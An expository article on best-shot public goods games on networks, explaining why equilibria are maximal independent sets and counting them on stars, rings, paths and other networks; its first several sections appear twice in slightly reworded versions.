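# Best-Shot Games on Networks: Equilibria, Free Riding and Under-Provision

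## The game and its rule

A best-shot game on a network models free riding among neighbours. Each player decides whether to buy something that their direct neighbours can also use, and one purchase is enough for the buyer and all of those neighbours. Players would most like a neighbour to buy it, but would rather buy it themselves than go without. Economists use the game to study local public goods, which people near the provider can use without paying.

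*Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2018) gives the example of a region whose municipalities each decide whether to have a library. Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order along a valley, and people will travel to a library in the next town but no further. The towns form a network in which those within reach of each other are linked. Linked towns are neighbours, and a town's degree is the number of neighbours it has, which is 1 for A and D and 2 for B and C. Each town has two possible actions, to build (1) or not to build (0). Having a library within reach is worth 10 to a town, and building one costs 6.

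If B alone builds, A and C use B's library and get 10 each, while B gets 4, which is 10 minus the building cost of 6. D has no library within reach and gets 0, so D's best reply, meaning the action that gives D the highest payoff given what the others do, is to build and get 4. Once B and D are both building, no town wants to change. Either builder would drop from 4 to 0 by not building, and A or C would drop from 10 to 4 by building. This is a pure equilibrium, meaning a profile of definite actions (nobody randomizes) in which no player gains by changing their own action alone. The valley also has equilibria in which A and C build, or A and D. B and C can't both build in equilibrium, since either of them would save 6 by leaving the job to the other.

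### Payoffs and best replies

In general, write v for the value to a player of having the good within reach and c for the cost of providing it, with 0 < c < v. The survey by Jackson and Zenou (2012), *Games on Networks*, sets out the payoffs in the same form, with v equal to 1:

- A player who contributes gets v − c, whatever the neighbours do.
- A player who does not contribute, but has at least one neighbour who does, gets v.
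- A player who does not contribute and has no contributing neighbour gets 0.

A player who chooses 1 is a contributor, and a player who chooses 0 and relies on a neighbour is a free rider. A player is served if the player or at least one neighbour contributes.

The best-shot rule is that a player's best reply is to contribute if and only if every neighbour plays 0. If no neighbour contributes, contributing yields v − c and not contributing yields 0, so contributing is better because c is below v. If at least one neighbour contributes, contributing still yields v − c but free riding yields v, which is better because c is above zero. Further contributing neighbours don't change these payoffs. A player with no neighbours always contributes.

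*Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (2022) expresses the rule as a list of best replies, one for each possible number of contributing neighbours, starting from zero. For the best-shot game, the list is 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Other lists of 0s and 1s describe a large family of related public goods games. The pure equilibria of the best-shot game correspond to the network's maximal independent sets.

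Both inequalities in 0 < c < v have to be strict. If c equalled v, a player with no contributing neighbour would be indifferent between contributing and not contributing. If c were zero, a player with a contributing neighbour would be indifferent too. If c were above v, nobody would contribute.

The two comparisons don't require all players to face the same cost. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), in *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, give each player a separate cost between 0 and the common value of 1. Player i then compares v − cᵢ with 0, or v − cᵢ with v, and the answers are the same as before as long as cᵢ lies strictly between 0 and v. The equilibria are therefore the same sets of contributors as under equal costs, but the total payoff now depends on the contributors' individual costs. Suppose two neighbouring towns each value a library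 at 10, and building it would cost one town 2 and the other 9. Exactly one town builds in either equilibrium, but their combined payoff is 18 if the low-cost town builds and 11 if the high-cost town does. The second outcome is still an equilibrium because the low-cost town's best reply is to free ride when the high-cost town builds.

Players need very little information to follow the rule. Computer scientists call a game of this type, in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of direct neighbours, a graphical game. Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, use the fact that each player in such a game can check for equilibrium by looking one link away. If every player finds that their own action is a best reply to what the neighbours do, the whole network is in equilibrium, however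 large it is. (Getting there is harder than checking.)

### Where the game comes from

The term "best-shot" predates the network version of the game. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer published a paper about public goods in a single group, where whatever the group produces is available to every member. The standard account added up the members' contributions. As Arce and Sandler recount in *Transnational public goods* (2001), Hirshleifer extended it to two other ways of combining contributions. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, which keeps out the sea only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the amount. Arce and Sandler's example is research, where the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone.

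If three members contribute 2, 3 and 7 units, the group has 12 units of a good that depends on the sum, 2 units of a weakest-link good and 7 units of a best-shot good. If the member giving 3 gives 4 instead, the sum rises to 13 and the other two amounts stay the same.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with city walls. A city may have one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, one wall of uneven height that attackers will cross at the lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest matters. Varian notes that many real systems mix these cases, and Hirshleifer had already studied some of the mixtures. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights of 1 produce the sum, while a weight of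 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the others produces the weakest link. Goods between these two have weights that fall as the contributions get larger. A weight of 1 on the largest contribution and 0 on the others would produce the best shot.

The network game differs from Hirshleifer's best-shot game in that contributions are all or nothing and the benefit reaches only direct neighbours instead of the whole group. The single group is the special case of a complete network, where everyone is everyone else's neighbour, and *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) describes Hirshleifer's game as the one played on this network. Exactly one player contributes there under the best-shot rule.

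Dall'Asta and colleagues credit the name of the network version to *Network Games*, a 2006 paper by Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2010. The paper probably did much to popularize the name, but Galeotti and colleagues may not have coined it. Their footnote that the game "is sometimes referred to as the best-shot game" suggests that the phrase was already in use. They take their opening example from earlier work by Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton, published in 2007, on networks where players may contribute any amount.

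### Substitutes, dilemmas and coordination

The best-shot game is a game of strategic substitutes, which means that a player's gain from playing 1 instead of 0 never rises as neighbours raise their actions. The gain is v − c if no neighbour contributes and (v − c) − v, or −c, if one or more do. It falls only once, by the full v, when the first neighbour contributes. In the valley, the gain from building is 4 for a town with no library next door and −6 for a town with one or more.

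The opposite property is strategic complements, where a player wants to do more when others do more. Which property a game has, if either, depends heavily on how contributions combine. The table shows one town's payoff in a two-town game. The complete good is worth 10 to each town, and a contribution costs 6. In the sum column, each contribution supplies half of the good. In the minimum column, the good is supplied only if both towns contribute, and in the maximum column, one contribution supplies all of it.

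| This town | The other town | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contributes | contributes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| contributes | does not | −1 | −6 | 4 |
| does not | contributes | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| does not | does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum column is a prisoner's dilemma. Not contributing pays more whatever the other town does (5 against 4, and 0 against −1), so both towns hold back and get 0, although both would get 4 if they contributed. People often have this game in mind when they talk about free riding, and the best-shot game differs from it in an important way. In the maximum column a town that expects the other to do nothing is better off contributing. Somebody always provides the good in equilibrium, and the conflict is over who pays: the contributor gets 4 and the free rider 10. (Adding up contributions does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. It does here because a town's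 own half of the good, worth 5, falls short of the cost of 6. At a cost of 4 both towns would contribute regardless.)

The minimum column is a coordination game, in which players want to match. A town gains by contributing if the other town contributes and loses if it doesn't, so in equilibrium either both contribute or neither does. Jackson and Zenou's example of a coordination game on a network is the majority game, in which a player wants to do what more than half of the neighbours do, as when people choose whether to go to a party. Everyone playing 0 is an equilibrium of the majority game but never of the best-shot game, because there any player would contribute if no one else did.

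The game of Chicken, or Hawk-Dove, is a closer relative. In it, two players each want to do the opposite of what the other does. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) classes both it and the best-shot game as two-action games of strategic substitutes. On a network, a Hawk-Dove player collects a payoff from each neighbour separately, so the best reply depends on the share of neighbours taking each action, and one neighbour out of ten may be too few to change it. In the best-shot game, one contributing neighbour is always enough to make not contributing the best reply, however many neighbours the player has.

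### Which cases fit

Besides libraries, Dall'Asta and colleagues give as examples fire brigades shared between municipalities, farmers or firms trying a new technology whose results their contacts can observe, and employees sharing cars to work, where playing 1 means taking the car. Jackson and Zenou mention buying a book that is easy to lend, or learning to do something and then explaining it to friends. Galeotti and colleagues add vaccination.

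All of these examples assume that once a player or one of their neighbours provides the good, more of it is worth nothing to that player. The book fits this assumption well, at least if the friends can wait their turn to read it. A car fits only if it has enough seats for everyone who needs a ride. Vaccination seems to me the weakest example, because a person with one vaccinated friend can still catch the disease from another.

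## The game and its rule

In game theory, a best-shot game on a network models free riding among neighbours. Each player decides whether to buy a good that their direct neighbours can also use, and one purchase is enough for the buyer and all of those neighbours. Players most prefer that a neighbour buy the good, but would rather buy it themselves than go without. Economists use the game to study local public goods, which people near the provider can use without paying.

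*Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2018) gives the example of a region whose municipalities each decide whether to have a library. Suppose that four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order along a valley, and that people will travel to a library in the next town but no further. Towns within reach of each other are linked and are called neighbours, and the towns and their links form a network. A town's degree is the number of neighbours it has, so A and D have degree 1, and B and C have degree 2. Each town chooses either to build a library (action 1) or not to build one (action 0). Having a library within reach is worth 10 to a town, and building one costs 6.

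If B alone builds, A and C use B's library and get 10 each. B gets 10 less the cost, which is 4. D has no library within reach and gets 0. D's best reply, the action that gives D the highest payoff given what the others do, is to build and get 4 instead of 0. Once B and D both build, either would drop from 4 to 0 by not building, and A or C would drop from 10 to 4 by building. This is a pure equilibrium, a profile of definite actions (nobody randomizes) in which no player gains by changing their own action alone. In the valley's other equilibria, the builders could be A and C, or A and D. They could not be B and C, since either would save 6 by using the other's library instead of building.

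### Payoffs and best replies

In general, write v for the value to a player of having the good within reach and c for the cost of providing it, with 0 < c < v. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in their survey *Games on Networks*, set out the payoffs in the same form, with v equal to 1:

- A player who contributes gets v − c, whatever the neighbours do.
- A player who does not contribute, but has at least one neighbour who does, gets v.
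- A player who does not contribute and has no contributing neighbour gets 0.

A player who plays 1 is a contributor, and one who plays 0 and relies on a neighbour is a free rider. A player is served if they or at least one neighbour contributes.

If no neighbour contributes, a player gets v − c by contributing and 0 otherwise. Contributing gives the higher payoff because c is below v. If at least one neighbour contributes, the player gets v − c by contributing and v by free riding. Free riding then gives the higher payoff because c is above zero, and additional contributing neighbours don't change either payoff. The best reply, known as the best-shot rule, is therefore to contribute if and only if every neighbour plays 0. A player with no neighbours always contributes.

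*Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (2022) expresses the rule as a list of best replies, one for each possible number of contributing neighbours, starting from zero. For the best-shot game the list is 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Other lists of 0s and 1s describe other public goods games. The pure equilibria of the best-shot game correspond to the network's maximal independent sets.

Both inequalities in 0 < c < v have to be strict. If c equalled v, a player with no contributing neighbour would be indifferent between contributing and not contributing, and if c were zero, so would a player with a contributing neighbour. If c were above v, nobody would contribute.

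Players need not all face the same cost. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2021) allows each player a separate cost between 0 and the common value of 1. Player i then compares v − cᵢ with 0 if no neighbour contributes, and with v if one does. As long as every cᵢ lies strictly between 0 and v, the best replies are the same as under equal costs, and so are the equilibrium sets of contributors. The total payoff, however, depends on who contributes. Suppose two neighbouring towns both value a library at 10, and building one would cost the first town 2 and the second 9. In either equilibrium exactly one town builds, but their combined payoff is 18 if the first builds and 11 if the second does. Both outcomes are equally stable, because the first town's best reply to a library next door is still to free ride.

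Players need very little information to follow the rule. Computer scientists use the term graphical game for any game in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of direct neighbours. Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, build on the fact that each player in such a game can check for equilibrium by looking one link away. If every player finds that their own action is a best reply to what the neighbours do, the whole network is in equilibrium, however large it is. (Getting there can be harder than checking.)

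### Where the game comes from

The name "best-shot" is older than the network version of the game. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer published a paper about public goods in a single group, where the total provided is available to every member. The standard account added up the members' contributions. Hirshleifer extended it to two other ways of combining contributions, as Arce and Sandler recount in *Transnational public goods* (2001). For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, which keeps out the sea only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the amount. Arce and Sandler's example is research, where one team's discovery is enough for all.

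If three members contribute 2, 3 and 7 units, the group has 12 units of a good that depends on the sum, 2 units of a weakest-link good and 7 units of a best-shot good. If the member giving 3 gives 4 instead, the sum rises to 13, but the minimum and maximum stay the same.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, illustrates the same distinction with city walls. A city may have one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, one wall that is only as good as its lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest matters. Varian notes that many real systems mix these cases, and Hirshleifer worked on some of the mixtures. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights of 1 produce the sum, and a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution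 and 0 on the others produces the weakest link. Goods between those extremes have weights that fall as the contributions get larger. A weight of 1 on the largest contribution and 0 on the others would produce the best shot.

The network game differs from Hirshleifer's best-shot good in that contributions are all or nothing and the benefit reaches only direct neighbours instead of the whole group. The single group remains a special case, the complete network, in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) traces the game on complete networks to Hirshleifer. In this case, the best-shot rule leaves exactly one contributor.

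Dall'Asta and colleagues credit the name of the network version to *Network Games*, by Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006, final version 2010). The name may already have been in use, since a footnote in that paper says the game "is sometimes referred to as the best-shot game". *Network Games* takes the setting of its opening example from work that Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton published in 2007, on networks where players may contribute any amount.

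### Substitutes, dilemmas and coordination

The best-shot game is a game of strategic substitutes, meaning that the more others do, the less a player wants to do. Formally, a player's gain from playing 1 instead of 0 must never rise as neighbours raise their actions. This gain is v − c with no contributing neighbour and (v − c) − v = −c with one or more, so it falls only once, by v, when the first neighbour contributes. In the valley, a town's gain from building is 4 if there is no library next door and −6 if there is at least one.

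The opposite property is strategic complements, where a player wants to do more when others do more. How contributions combine makes a great difference. The table shows one town's payoff in a game between two towns. The complete good is worth 10 to each town, and a contribution costs 6. In the sum column, each contribution supplies half of the good. In the minimum column, the good is supplied only if both towns contribute, and in the maximum column, one contribution supplies all of it.

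| This town | The other town | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contributes | contributes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| contributes | does not | −1 | −6 | 4 |
| does not | contributes | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| does not | does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum column is a prisoner's dilemma. Not contributing pays more whatever the other town does (5 against 4, and 0 against −1), so both towns hold back and get 0, although both would get 4 if they contributed. People often have this game in mind when they talk about free riding, but the best-shot game works differently. In the maximum column a town that expects the other to do nothing is better off contributing. Somebody provides the good in every pure equilibrium, and the conflict is over who pays: the contributor gets 4 and the free rider 10. (Adding up contributions does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. It does here because a town's own half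 of the good, worth 5, falls short of the cost of 6. At a cost of 4 both towns would contribute regardless.)

The minimum column is a coordination game, in which players want to match. A town gains from contributing if the other town also contributes and loses from it otherwise, so in the pure equilibria either both contribute or neither does. Jackson and Zenou's example of such a game on a network is the majority game, in which a player wants to do what more than half of the neighbours do, as when people choose whether to go to a party. Everyone playing 0 is an equilibrium of the majority game but never of the best-shot game, where every player would then want to contribute.

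A closer relative is the game of Chicken, or Hawk-Dove, in which two players each want to do the opposite of what the other does. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) classes both it and the best-shot game as games of strategic substitutes with two actions. On a network, a Hawk-Dove player collects a payoff from each neighbour separately, so the best reply depends on the share of neighbours taking each action, and one neighbour out of ten may be too few to change it. In the best-shot game, one contributing neighbour is always enough to make not contributing the best reply, however many neighbours the player has.

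### Which cases fit

Besides libraries, Dall'Asta and colleagues suggest fire brigades, employees sharing cars to work (where playing 1 means taking the car), and farmers or firms trying out a new technology and passing on what they learn. Jackson and Zenou mention buying a book that is easy to lend, or learning how to do something and then explaining it to others. Galeotti and colleagues add vaccination.

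All of these examples assume that once a player or one of their neighbours provides the good, more of it is worth nothing to that player. The book fits this assumption well, at least if friends can wait to borrow it. A car fits only if it has enough seats. Vaccination is probably the weakest example, since a person with one vaccinated friend can still catch the disease from someone else.

The rule can hold even when sharing is imperfect. Suppose a neighbour's good is worth only w to a player who free rides, where w is less than v. The player still free rides as long as w is more than v − c. In the valley, a town will rely on the library next door if that library is worth more than 4 to it, so a little crowding or a small charge for outsiders would lower the town's payoff without changing what it does. If the library is worth less than 4 to it, the town builds its own, and the best-shot rule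 no longer describes its behaviour.

Research fits the best-shot game poorly when an attempt can fail. Suppose a cure is worth 10 to each of two laboratories, an attempt costs 2, and each attempt independently has a one-half chance of success. A laboratory that leaves the work to its neighbour has an expected payoff of 5. If it also tries, the chance of at least one success rises to three quarters and its expected payoff is 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, so both laboratories try.

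Arce and Sandler think that few cross-border problems involve pure best-shot goods. They find "better-shot" goods more realistic, where the largest contribution matters most but smaller ones still add something. Their examples include monitoring of the atmosphere and the two polio vaccines, Salk's and Sabin's, where the second-best effort still brought benefits. In their numerical example, two players can each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If one gives 2 units and the other gives nothing, the contributor gets 3 and the other gets 7. If the other gives 1 unit instead, the main contributor's payoff rises to 5 and the helper's stays at 7. Both outcomes are equilibria, but in the better one both neighbours contribute, which never happens in equilibrium under the best-shot rule.

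## Why equilibria are maximal independent sets, and what they look like on simple networks

The valley with four towns has three equilibria: A and C build, A and D build, or B and D build. In each, no two builders are neighbours, and every town that doesn't build has a neighbour that does. On any network, a set of contributors is an equilibrium of the best-shot game exactly when it has these two properties. Graph theorists call such a set a maximal independent set, and they were counting these sets well before economists studied the game on networks.

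An independent set is a set of players no two of whom are neighbours. It is maximal if no other player can join it without having a neighbour in it. In the valley, A alone is an independent set but not a maximal one, because C or D could join. A dominating set is a set such that every player is in it or has a neighbour in it. An independent set is maximal exactly when it is also dominating, since a player who could still join is a player outside the set with no neighbour inside it. (Jackson and Zenou use a narrower definition of a dominating set, which also requires a path between any two members that stays within the set. The equilibria don't need to meet that requirement.)

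### The proof in both directions

In any pure equilibrium of a best-shot game, the contributors form an independent set, because two neighbouring contributors would each want to stop. They also form a dominating set, because a non-contributor with no contributing neighbour would want to start. A set that is both independent and dominating is a maximal independent set.

For the converse, take any maximal independent set and suppose its members contribute and nobody else does. No contributor has a contributing neighbour, so each of them does best to contribute. Every player outside the set has at least one contributing neighbour, since otherwise we could add that player and the set would still be independent, so each of them does best to free ride. Nobody gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

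The best-shot rule holds whenever 0 < c < v, so the equilibria depend only on the network, and results about graphs apply directly to the game.

Dall'Asta and colleagues express the two properties as conditions that can be checked one at a time. For every link, at most one of the two players contributes. Every player either contributes or has a neighbour who does. The valley has three links and four players, so an equilibrium there has to meet seven conditions. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* treats the link conditions as a packing problem, which limits how many players can contribute, and the player conditions as a covering problem, which limits how few can.

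*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) established the correspondence between equilibria and maximal independent sets for a game in which players may contribute any amount. In that game it holds only for specialized equilibria, in which each player gives either a fixed full amount or nothing, whereas in the best-shot game it holds for every pure equilibrium.

### Building an equilibrium

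Some games of strategic substitutes have no pure equilibrium, but the best-shot game always has at least one. Jackson and Zenou describe a simple way to build it:

1. Pick any player, make them a contributor, and make all their neighbours free riders.
2. Pick any player who has no role yet, make them a contributor, and make their remaining neighbours free riders.
3. Repeat the second step until everyone has a role.

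When a player is chosen to contribute, their neighbours immediately become free riders, so no two contributors can be neighbours. Every free rider has a contributing neighbour, because players become free riders only when a neighbour is chosen. The contributors therefore form a maximal independent set. In the valley, choosing C first makes B and D free riders and leaves only A, who also contributes.

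The procedure works because later choices never give earlier players a reason to change theirs, which isn't true of every public goods game. In one variant, a player contributes if at most one neighbour does. *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* proves that this game also has a pure equilibrium on every network, but a single pass through the players may not find it. Suppose three players stand in a row, and the middle one decides first and contributes. Each end player then has one contributing neighbour and contributes too. The middle player now has two contributing neighbours and wants to stop.

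In the best-shot game, the procedure can start with any player, so every player contributes in at least one equilibrium. More generally, if no two players in a group are neighbours, picking them first leads to an equilibrium in which they all contribute. The procedure can therefore produce any equilibrium by picking its contributors first.

Any player with a neighbour also free rides in some equilibrium, such as one built by picking that neighbour first. So a network with at least one link has at least two equilibria. If a network contains k players who are all neighbours of one another, it has at least k equilibria, because each of these players contributes in some equilibrium and no two contribute in the same one.

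Choosing free riders in advance is harder. A and B can't both free ride in the valley, because B is A's only neighbour. A group can free ride together only if there is a set of players outside it, no two of them neighbours, that includes a neighbour of every group member.

### Maximal and maximum

A maximum independent set is an independent set of the largest possible size. It is always maximal, because a set that another player could join would not be the largest. But a maximal set need not be maximum, as three towns in a row, P, Q and R, show. Q alone is a maximal independent set, because both other towns are its neighbours. P and R together form another, which is also maximum. Both sets give equilibria, the first with one library and the second with two.

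Abbreviations in the literature make maximal and maximum independent sets easy to confuse. *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025), on computing equilibria with neutral atoms, uses mIS for maximal and MIS for maximum, while *Counting non-isomorphic maximal independent sets of the n-cycle graph* (Bisdorff and Marichal, 2008) uses MIS for maximal. Maximum sets are the equilibria with the fewest free riders, as *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* points out, but because everyone is served in every equilibrium, they also have the highest total cost when individual costs are equal.

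Equilibria can differ in size, but adding contributors to one equilibrium never produces another. Every free rider in an equilibrium has a neighbour who contributes. Adding that free rider, with or without others, would make two neighbours both contribute, which can't happen in equilibrium.

Moving from one equilibrium to another therefore requires at least one player to start contributing and at least one to stop. A planner who thinks an equilibrium has too many contributors can't improve it just by excusing some of them, because each excused player would go without the good unless a neighbor started contributing.

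Jackson and Zenou explain that, under mild conditions, a game of strategic complements has a highest equilibrium, in which every player does at least as much as in any other equilibrium, and a lowest one, in which every player does no more than in any other. The best-shot game has neither, unless the network has no links, in which case the equilibrium is unique.

### Complete networks, stars and two-sided networks

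The number of equilibria and the number of contributors vary a great deal between networks. The table compares six networks of twelve players. Each network has 4,096 possible action profiles.

| Network | Equilibria | Fewest contributors | Most contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Star with 11 leaves | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Complete bipartite, groups of 4 and 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ring | 29 | 4 | 6 |
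| Path | 28 | 4 | 6 |
| Four separate triangles | 81 | 4 | 4 |

The single contributor in a complete network can be any of the n players, which gives n equilibria.

A star with n players has a hub linked to every other player. The other players, the leaves, are linked only to the hub. If the hub contributes, every leaf free rides. If the hub doesn't, every leaf has to contribute. So there are two equilibria, one with a single contributor and one with n − 1. No network of n players with at least one link can have a wider range in the number of contributors, because at least one player contributes in any equilibrium and two linked players never both contribute.

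The star is a special case of a complete bipartite network, in which players form two groups and each player's neighbours are exactly the members of the other group. If one player contributes, everyone in the other group free rides. The rest of the contributor's own group then have no contributing neighbour, so they must contribute too. In equilibrium, one whole group contributes and the other free rides. With groups of 4 and 8, there are either 4 contributors or 8.

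One player from each group would be enough to serve all twelve. These two players form a dominating set but not an independent one, because they are neighbours. Either would stop contributing because the other contributes.

### Rings and paths

On a ring, every player has two neighbours. Contributors can't be neighbours, so there is at least one free rider between consecutive contributors. There can't be three or more, because a free rider in the middle would have no contributing neighbour. So consecutive contributors are always two or three steps apart.

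With k contributors there are k such gaps, and their lengths add up to n. The sum is at least 2k and at most 3k, so k lies between n/3 rounded up and n/2 rounded down. Every whole number in this range occurs. An equilibrium with k contributors has n − 2k gaps of three steps, and its other gaps are two steps long.

A ring of six players, numbered 1 to 6, has five equilibria:

- Players 1, 3 and 5 contribute.
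- Players 2, 4 and 6 contribute.
- Players 1 and 4 contribute.
- Players 2 and 5 contribute.
- Players 3 and 6 contribute.

Bisdorff and Marichal treat two equilibria as the same if rotating or reflecting the ring changes one into the other. By that standard, the ring of six has only two equilibria, one with gaps of 2, 2 and 2 and one with gaps of 3 and 3.

Counting all of them separately gives the Perrin numbers, a sequence in which each term is the sum of the terms two and three places before it. Writing p(n) for the number of equilibria on a ring of n players, p(n) = p(n − 2) + p(n − 3), starting from p(1) = 0, p(2) = 2 and p(3) = 3. The terms from p(4) to p(12) are 2, 5, 5, 7, 10, 12, 17, 22 and 29. (A "ring" of one or two players isn't really a ring, but these values make the formula work.)

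Bisdorff and Marichal give a short proof, which they credit to Vincent Vatter. The two contributors with the highest numbers are two or three steps apart. Removing the higher-numbered one and the free riders between them, then closing up the ring, leaves an equilibrium on a ring with two or three fewer players. This step is reversible. On the ring of six, the two equilibria with three contributors shrink to the two equilibria of a ring of four, and the three with two contributors shrink to the three equilibria of a triangle.

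To count the equilibria with k contributors, we choose one contributor's position, which can be done in n ways, and then decide which of the k gaps that follow are the long ones. This counts each equilibrium k times, once for each contributor it could start from, so the number of equilibria is n/k times the number of ways of choosing n − 2k gaps out of k. A ring of twelve has 3 equilibria with four contributors, 24 with five and 2 with six, so few of its equilibria have the smallest or largest possible number of contributors.

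A path is a ring with one link missing, and the valley is a path of four. Contributors are again two or three steps apart. The first must be player 1 or player 2, since otherwise player 1 would not be served, and the last must be player n − 1 or player n. The number of contributors ranges from n/3 to n/2, both rounded up. The upper limit can be one higher than on a ring of the same size, because both end players can contribute.

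A small trick turns the ends into ordinary gaps. Imagine an extra contributor two places before player 1 and another two places after player n. They are n + 3 steps apart, and all the gaps between them, including the ones at the ends, are now two or three steps. So the equilibria of a path of n players correspond to the ways of writing n + 3 as an ordered sum of 2s and 3s. For the valley, n + 3 is 7, and there are three ways:

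- 2 + 2 + 3, where A and C build.
- 2 + 3 + 2, where A and D build.
- 3 + 2 + 2, where B and D build.

Bisdorff and Marichal show that the number of such sums follows the Padovan sequence, which has the same recurrence as the Perrin numbers but different starting values. For both rings and paths, the number of equilibria eventually grows by about 32 per cent with each additional player.

### The largest possible number of equilibria

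If a network consists of separate pieces, play in one piece doesn't affect the others, so the total number of equilibria is the product of the numbers for each piece. A triangle has three equilibria, each with one contributor. A network of n/3 separate triangles therefore has 3^(n/3) equilibria, which is 81 for twelve players and 59,049 for thirty.

John Moon and Leo Moser proved in 1965 that a network of n players has at most 3^(n/3) maximal independent sets, as *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* recounts. The bound has a short proof, which uses the fact that in equilibrium every player either contributes or has a neighbor who does.

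The bound of 3^(n/3) equilibria for a network of n players can be proved by induction. If a player with the fewest neighbours has d of them, then in any equilibrium at least one of these d + 1 people contributes. When one of them, u, contributes, all of u's neighbours free ride, and there are at least d of them. The other contributors form an equilibrium of the network left after removing u and u's neighbours, which has at most n − d − 1 players. If the bound holds for smaller networks, then u contributes in at most 3^((n − d − 1)/3) equilibria. There are d + 1 choices of u, so the whole network has at most (d + 1) × 3^((n − d − 1)/3) equilibria. This is no more than 3^(n/3), because a whole number g is never larger than 3^(g/3). The bound holds for an empty network, which has one (empty) equilibrium, so it holds for networks of every size.

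The last step also shows why triangles are special, since g equals 3^(g/3) only when g is 3. Twelve players have 2^6 = 64 equilibria when split into six separate pairs, and 4^3 = 64 when split into three separate complete groups of four.

Networks without triangles have a lower maximum of 2^(n/2) equilibria, reached when the players form separate linked pairs. In *Maximal Independent Sets In Graphs With At Most r Cycles*, Goh, Koh and colleagues found the maximum for networks with at most r cycles, and for connected networks of this kind with at least 3r players. Many networks have far fewer equilibria than these limits allow. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour's nine-player example has 11, while three separate triangles, also with nine players, have 27.

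### Well-covered networks

The separate triangles have a very large number of equilibria, but all of them have the same number of contributors. Graph theorists call a network with this property well-covered. Every maximal independent set in such a network is also a maximum one, so which equilibrium the players reach affects who contributes but not how many do.

Complete networks are well-covered, as are complete bipartite networks with two groups of equal size. *On graphs admitting two disjoint maximum independent sets* (2018) notes that the only well-covered rings are those with 3, 4, 5 or 7 players. This agrees with the limits for rings given above. With seven players, 7/3 rounded up and 7/2 rounded down are both 3. With six players the limits are 2 and 3, and they also differ for every ring of eight or more players.

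The valley is also well-covered, because every equilibrium has two builders. The mathematician Michael Plummer found a simple test for networks without cycles in which everyone has a neighbour. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, explain the test by calling a player with only one neighbour a "dependant" and that neighbour a "guardian". Such a network is well-covered if and only if every player is a dependant or a guardian and each guardian has exactly one dependant. In the valley, B is the guardian of A, and C is the guardian of D. The row of three towns fails the test because Q has two dependants.

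A network that passes is well-covered because each guardian and their dependant include exactly one contributor. They can't both contribute, because they are neighbours, and they can't both free ride, because then the dependant would have no neighbour who contributes. Exactly half of the players therefore contribute in every equilibrium.

This half of the argument also holds for networks with cycles. If each player in any network is given one new neighbour who has no other links, the resulting network is well-covered. A ring of five, for example, becomes a network of ten players with five contributors in every equilibrium. Any set of ring players in which no two are neighbours can contribute, and the new neighbours of the other ring players make up the rest. There are 11 such sets (the empty set, five single players and five pairs), so there are 11 equilibria.

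Players on the same enlarged ring of five can't take turns so that nobody contributes twice in a row, as players on a star could by alternating between its two equilibria. Any two equilibria on the enlarged ring share at least one contributor, as *On graphs admitting two disjoint maximum independent sets* points out. A dependant contributes whenever their guardian doesn't, so for no dependant to contribute in both equilibria, every ring player would have to contribute in one or the other. Neighbours can't contribute in the same equilibrium, so the two equilibria would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of players.

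Outside special families such as these, there is no known fast method for recognizing a well-covered network.

### What a player's degree predicts

On a star, the hub contributes in one equilibrium, serving all the leaves, and free rides on their contributions in the other. It earns less than the leaves when it contributes and more when it free rides. Galeotti and colleagues use this example to show that even a very simple network allows opposite relationships between degree and behaviour.

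Players with the same degree can also behave differently. On a ring, all players have two neighbours and identical positions, yet some contribute and others free ride. Degree alone determines a player's action only when the player has no neighbours, since anyone with at least one neighbour contributes in some equilibria and free rides in others.

The degrees of the contributors also put limits on how many there are. Suppose a network has n players and m links, and k players contribute. Each link has at most one contributor, so the contributors' degrees add up to at most m. Each of the n − k free riders is linked to a contributor, so these degrees also add up to at least n − k. A ring has n links and every player has degree 2, so 2k is between n − k and n, which again puts k between n/3 and n/2.

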